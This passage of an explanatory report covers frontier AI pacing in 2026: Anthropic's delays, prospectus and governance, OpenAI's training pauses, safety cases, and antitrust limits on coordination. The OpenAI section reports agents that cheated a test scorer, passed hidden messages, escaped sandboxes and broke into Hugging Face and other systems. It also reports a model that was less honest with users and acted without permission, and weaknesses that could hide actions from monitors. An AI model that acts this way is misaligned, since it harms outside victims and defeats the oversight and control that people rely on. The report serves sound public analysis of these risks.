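| Staff moves | Other work by dozens of technical employees, and soon by more than 100 others | The work of everyone else, out of about 5,300 employees in September |

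Amodei said no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic is using the time to make its model weights harder to steal and its models' behaviour more reliable. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Only the 14-day wait acts directly on the self-improvement loop. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which makes sense for a loop that keeps speeding up. In the earlier example of halving design times, an unlimited number of generations fitted into two years. If every machine must first wait 14 days, only three successors arrive in that time. However fast design becomes, the wait allows at most 26 generations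 a year. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six a year.

At today's speeds, the 14-day wait slows development much less. If a new generation takes four months, the wait adds at most 12 percent to that time, and less in practice because staff and older models keep working. The rule also depends on what counts as a new model that "advances the frontier". A company could make many small improvements to one model and call none of them new.

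Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects of these limits with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay and the postponed model can start from better methods. Lifland thinks this last estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians from wide ranges.

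Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead and still give the world almost no extra time. But Lifland's figure leaves out the security work, which could matter more than the lost days if it stops someone from stealing the next model.

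The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per model generation is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now says that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and that the driver should stop the car.

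Tech Trenches argues that outsiders could not verify even a much longer wait. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. The company also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. A public log of the jobs that used each new model would help, but Amodei's essay does not promise one. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved the training run, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

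### The race to the top

If six weeks make so little direct difference, the case for limits on one company depends mainly on the "race to the top" that Anthropic hopes to start. Amodei says this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread it, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some good practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

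There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's limits on itself. After Anthropic published its scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released their own frameworks with capability thresholds, though companies with the same worries might have reached the same idea independently. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, are a better example. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls both commitments excellent but finds that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

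It is harder to attribute the slowdowns to Anthropic's example. Axios reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has paused some training and offered some models to selected partners first. But by then OpenAI's own agents had attacked an outside company, which was reason enough to slow down. On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI also declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches points out that the declaration had no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcer.

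By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and it claims first place on an index of coding agents for the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon. These launches followed Amodei's September call for a slower pace but came too early to be a response to the November steps. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

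So far, rivals seem readier to copy practices that barely weaken their competitive position, such as publishing a framework or admitting evaluators. A delay is different because it gives more time to any rival that doesn't copy it. thezvi adds that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also draws its rivals into that race, which isn't worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's safety practices to get hired, which leads other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about safety.

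### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, published one on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Its initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Nearly a third of the 335-page filing covers risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that might resist shutdown, and of new models arriving too quickly for the company to evaluate. Anthropic also told investors that its models sometimes notice when they are being tested, which limits what tests can establish. The draft that reporters saw gave no figure for safety spending. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that in a sample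 week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety.

The revenue figures help explain why investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times as much as the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 alone. Most of the loss, about $72 billion, reflects the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments that Anthropic had issued to raise money.

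Anthropic's cloud computing contracts are a more serious constraint on any pause. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic can afford to delay one training run by six weeks, because the chips can serve customers and other research in the meantime. If it halted development and releases for a long time, it would owe the same amount while rivals took its customers.

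Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its scaling policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The filing came a few days before METR published its study of the company. An OpenAI employee who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional sees ample evidence that AI is speeding up AI research but almost none that models plan and carry out the development of their successors by themselves. On that reading, the disclosure concerns partial self-improvement, though even that may soon cross one of Anthropic's own thresholds.

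thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes from it that the company will admit evaluators but won't otherwise slow down alone. Amodei's essay five weeks later went a little further than that, and called full self-improvement dangerous for any company to attempt. Anthropic can hold both positions only if people keep real control of the research while AI does more and more of it.

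### Who could overrule a pause

Anthropic has arranged its ownership so that ordinary shareholders can't force it to hurry. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh profit against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legal structure gives cautious directors a justification for turning down profit, but doesn't specify how cautious they should be.

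Votes provide firmer protection. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains the two main blocks:

- **The founders.** The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Public shareholders, however many shares they buy, can never outvote it.
- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust.** This body, designed to have five independent trustees, elects and removes a majority of the board. Its share pays no dividends, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

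NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly; it would have to appoint directors willing to do so. It has also been slow to use its powers. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found only four directors on Anthropic's website after November 2024, although the trust should have filled more seats by then. thezvi thinks the trust is a good governance body but wasn't built for AI safety, and reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

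This structure deals with part of the problem in Miller's model, because Anthropic's investors can't vote for a reckless plan. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive and reduce the wealth of employees who hold stock.

The November delay did not drive down Anthropic's share price. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. On the day of the essay they rose 15.9 percent to $106.45. However, the index provider MSCI added the company to its global indexes that day, which obliged index funds to buy shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

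The structure does not address rivalry between labs, which is the problem in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Founders who are safe from their shareholders may still hate to lose to OpenAI or Google. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to cast the founders' votes, so four people who agree can defeat any shareholder campaign against a pause, or for a longer pause than the founders want.

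## OpenAI's pauses after its agents attacked outside systems

Unlike Anthropic's six-week delay, most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents in which its AI agents escaped from the isolated computers where the company was training or testing them. In the worst case, the agents broke into another company's systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to a cybersecurity test of 898 hacking exercises. The test included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these rarely gave up. They shared what they found by leaving messages through an internal software service not set up for messaging, and they reached the internet. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers. An unreleased research model,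 about as large as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had reached those answers, so they kept looking for a way to pass. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part in the attack.

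Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the same day that agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

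Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. They repaired the service, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had regained access to both the board and the internet.

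OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the attacks. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the attacks involved roughly 700 agents and were part of a wider effort to fool the test's scorer. However, OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the May warning and most of the agents' later campaign against OpenAI's own network.

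In early September Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI agents from the one that attacked Hugging Face had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident the company had not disclosed. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

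### What stopped and what restarted

OpenAI had already paused one model that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew staff access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways earlier tests had not caught, then restored limited access after building new tests and monitoring. The post came out on 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

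The later pauses mostly concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first of these on 18 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how they ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* relays the Wall Street Journal's report on the model OpenAI shelved.

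| When | What stopped | What continued | What OpenAI required before going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research; customer products | Hardened research environments; wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security rules for the run |
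| 7 August to 3 September | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, and its release | Astra work that met stricter controls | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning on the most capable models, and OpenAI's own use of them | Attacks by teams of AI agents on OpenAI's defences, as a test | Repairs; better monitoring and shutdown systems; no live internet in training |
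| From late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans to train later GPT-6 models from the same base | No restart; OpenAI dropped this version |

OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. It announced them in the company's name in its August and September posts, without identifying the person or committee that gave the order. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, sets out the formal process. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a safety committee of the board, on which Christiano now sits, oversees the result.

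Astra's delay is the only case in which a capability threshold was part of the reason. The framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to sell it. OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might qualify, and voluntarily told the White House of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra did qualify and that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI began the release two days later, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

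The September incident was much smaller than July's, but OpenAI's response was broader and better suited to addressing a possible singularity. A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. In mid-August, AI was still speeding up AI research even though the largest run was on hold. OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work, by the company's own count in Fortune. The September pause also took the most capable models out of internal use, so for eleven days it directly restricted the use of AI to improve AI.

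GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. She said it was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

By December 2026, OpenAI's frontier training had been running again for two months. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that agents now practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still lists GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company is holding back. It also requires a safety review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

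### Safety cases before training

In late September OpenAI proposed a rule that would make pauses less dependent on accidents. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

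A simplified, invented case for a run involving hacking exercises might look like this:

1. **Claim.** Agents in this run will not harm anyone outside the company.
2. **Argument.** Isolation keeps them off the internet. If an agent gets out anyway, monitors will notice, and staff will stop it before it does damage.
3. **Evidence.** Attempts to break the isolation have failed, the monitors catch misbehaviour that testers plant, and staff have stopped test runs in time.

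July's events show which parts of such a case would have helped. The evidence for isolation would have looked sound, because OpenAI had tested it and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. The argument about monitoring would have failed immediately, because the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The proposed guidelines also cover the investigation of earlier misbehaviour, which should have turned up the May sighting.

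The proposal's wording leaves a gap because it refers to training runs, and the attack happened during an evaluation. But the agents had learned during training to pass messages, so a case at that stage might still have revealed the problem.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November it said it had introduced safety cases. thezvi is not sure that they would be enough, but thinks the full version would be far better than current practice.

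I think who accepts the case matters more than how it is written. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator. OpenAI writes its own cases, and in its November post it says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" by the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee.

### Did danger stop the company?

Some of this record supports the view that firms stop when they see danger. No law required any of these pauses. OpenAI paused its largest training run and dropped a model it had planned to release. In September, it stopped more work after one agent briefly accessed a chatbot than it had after some larger failures earlier in the summer. Altman said at the time of the first pauses that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

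The less flattering reading is that the pauses were short, OpenAI decided for itself when to end them, and a release soon followed. Their length matters least, because two weeks is enough if the problem is fixed in that time. The restarts are more troubling. In early July OpenAI repaired a service and resumed its tests, and the agents reached the internet again almost immediately. In August it tightened isolation and restarted the big run on the 28th, and another agent reached the internet 23 days later. When OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its own defences, they escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws before the October restart, but they had either remained after the August repairs or appeared since.

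Outsiders had little chance to object, because OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed on the 1st. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported several further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may also have fewer people inside the company to judge its decisions. The Next Web, citing Axios, reports that the head of ethics and several senior alignment staff had left.

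OpenAI's pause of GPT-6.1 Astra is only limited evidence of restraint, because a model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. Altman attributed the decision to the "normal course" of business. The episode does show that one model's good test result is a poor guide to how the next will behave. According to OpenAI, in a test modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials when run without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Within a month of GPT-6 Astra's release, its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, had become worse at staying within its authority.

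On balance, the record shows that a frontier company will pause for days or weeks after an accident and will hold back a model that fails its tests. It contains no case of OpenAI abandoning a model that worked well solely because it was too dangerous. Astra came closest, but OpenAI released it within four weeks of the first warning.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says the August measures came at great cost, but its post gives no dollar figure for the delay. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than a hundredth of one percent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI has committed to AI infrastructure. Continued work on customer products during the August pause also protected the company's income.

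Monitoring may end up reducing the models' work more than the pauses do. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the model uses. With a fixed number of chips, monitored models can do about 17 percent less work, equivalent to switching them off for two months a year. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, and staff who cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes are expected to stop the run. In July, eleven days passed between the agents rebuilding their message board and setting off an alarm.

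OpenAI is paying this bill itself instead of charging customers for it. The company does not expect a profit before 2030 and is preparing to sell shares to the public, The Next Web reports, so it will have to defend such spending to new investors.

OpenAI stresses the competitive disadvantage of pausing. InfoCom reports that the company cites its training pause as an example of a choice it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new model at its Opus or Mythos level until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up first. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 that November.

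## The call for a common pace among AI companies

A company that pauses alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, cannot be sure its rivals will pause too. That summer, many of the people who build frontier models began asking for a way to slow down together.

### The July statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. It asks the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement requests the ability to slow development but does not call for a slowdown. It says that governments and industry may need the option to gain time, and that the world lacks the means to do so.

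Many of them have power over research. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

They mainly argue that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In the earlier race example, with enmity at 0.4, both teams would gain from an agreement to keep their safety at 0.8, but the runner-up would gain more by secretly breaking it.

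Some signatories added comments in a personal capacity. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI thought pacing could work only internationally and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called for a slowdown. He had come to think that spending more on safety was not enough if capabilities kept advancing at the same rate, and he gave two reasons.

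One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with similar faults but greater ability could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own. According to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, Google soon confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, but said the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real.

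Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them permanently, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
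3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators make the second step more plausible, because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can't check it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what companies might agree on. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate might have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could train it further or release it. Companies could also limit the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or the use of AI to improve AI.

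Amodei's third step is meant to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies during a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

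In 2023, an open letter called for a pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. He would use extra time now to run AI companies more reliably, align models with human values, work out what happens inside them, and test them for longer. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants AI to be used.

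This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one against the 2023 pause. Nobody needed a deceptive model to draft laws or work out how one company could check another's training runs. Three years later, the July signatories said these tools were still missing.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If those levels are three doublings of capability away and each doubling takes four months, models would reach them in a year. To gain one more year, frontier development as a whole would have to slow to half its present speed, and to gain two it would have to slow to a third. Lifland doubts that even that slowdown would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so it thinks an international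 deal will probably be necessary. It favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating.

In his November essay, Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether he disagrees with people who want a halt because he doubts that rivals can be trusted to join, or whether he would still disagree if a treaty bound them all.

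### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Holland & Knight explain that courts assess agreements between competitors in one of two ways:

- **Per se illegality.** Courts condemn price fixing, market sharing and bare agreements to restrict output without weighing any benefits.
- **The rule of reason.** Where a restriction accompanies a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits to competition against the harm.

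The choice between them largely decides the case. A pact to slow AI development looks like a restriction on output, and a court that classed it as a bare restriction would probably reject safety as a defence.

The law is strict because companies can profit from such pacts even when no danger exists. In a hypothetical example, two AI companies each spend $10 billion a year on research to win customers from each other, and split the market evenly. If both agree to spend only $5 billion, each saves $5 billion and they may still split the market evenly, but their customers get worse products. A judge could not tell from the agreement alone whether the companies had made it for safety or for money.

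Lawyers disagree about how a pact among AI companies would fare under antitrust law. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the laboratories made a pact harder to defend by talking about a slowdown, when they could have said they were writing safety protocols together, with delayed releases as a by-product. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output. He would defend it under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which can permit a restriction that serves a legitimate joint project.

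Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Lawfare, a site for legal analysis, points out that these details also make a pause look like an agreement among competitors about when to bring products to market. In its view, better wording can't solve this problem, because a vague pact is easier to defend in court but gives rivals much less reason to trust each other.

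Cooperation on safety carries less antitrust risk if each company remains free to set its own pace. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources as examples, though he thinks fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from these. Common standards can also cause trouble if companies treat them as a maximum. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

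### Waivers, guidance and letters

Amodei said the American government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The industry's later request apparently went further. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

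Congress could pass a safe harbour, a rule that protects a defined kind of cooperation from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only part of what a pacing agreement would need. Alternatively, Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any when it was written, after comments closed that May.

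Officials have mostly replied that no antitrust exemption is needed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies reassured companies sharing technical information about cyber threats.

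That reassurance does not cover the agreement Amodei wants. Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver, but he was referring to the safety talks OpenAI had been holding with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

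A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later, it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter therefore gives limited assurance to companies planning a multi-year commitment. A letter also does not prevent private lawsuits. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new suit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress.

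There is no sign that Congress or the agencies have granted an antitrust exemption. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed any special protection.

If a law set the pace, companies would not need an agreement with one another. In September, Amodei called regulation the most effective method because it would cover even companies that refuse to cooperate. He also proposed voluntary standards because laws take time. By 30 November he was concentrating on legislation, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a law could "ensure widespread compliance".

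### How the other leaders answered

**Sam Altman** agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators to OpenAI. According to Martin, Altman also said safety concerns would delay the company's stock-market listing. OpenAI's broad September pause began eight days after Amodei's essay, but an accident prompted it, not an agreement. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, offered a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

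**Elon Musk**, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he did not name a policy, and that xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. However, Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* reports that he called for a peer review system.

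Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support for a common pace. Google then released its four Gemini 4 models in about a month, which broke no agreement because none existed. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the time.

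Mark Zuckerberg responded without endorsing the plan, although several senior Meta researchers had signed the July statement. According to Clubic, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, since consumers will never buy a dangerous product. He distinguished between giving up on better cars and declining to sell faster ones until they are safe. His argument applies to faults that harm the buyer, but it does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim was not a customer and the model responsible was not for sale.

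**Jensen Huang**, the chief executive of Nvidia, opposed the idea most strongly. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls that in August he had told laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control. But in September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. He told CBS News that America should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", but added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. When President Trump phoned a conference to attack the slowdown, Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir". He later challenged Amodei's warnings in person at the White House, according to Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*.

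Huang sells chips to the companies in the race, so he has a commercial reason to want it to continue. His August advice also assumes that a company can slow down alone, but the July signatories said competition prevents this.

Several large AI stocks fell 4 to 8 percent after Amodei's essay, but some investors expected little to change. The fund manager Gene Munster thought the drop was excessive, and compared the proposal to slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195. If critical capability were a year away, a slowdown of that size would delay it by about nine days.

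### Would a common pace protect the leaders?

Many critics think the leading companies want to protect their lead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies because only rich, established ones could afford to comply. Amodei lent this criticism some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation but objected that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective".

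Whether a common pace protects incumbents depends on what the rules restrict. Compliance costs that fall on every developer hurt small companies most. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier lets a newcomer develop as fast as it can until it catches up with the leaders. The same limit then applies to the newcomer, which will find it hard to overtake them.

Critics disagree about who would benefit from a common pace. The American Conservative fears that Amodei's proposals could hurt open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and which it sees as perhaps the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" but warned that coordination could give open-source AI an advantage.

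Amodei replies that Anthropic has long accepted that arguing for rules brings accusations of regulatory capture. He can also point out that Anthropic took the first step without a waiver and that he prefers a law to a private deal. This does not refute the charge, since a company can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from the rules it recommends. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He concludes that people should take the warning seriously and therefore stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

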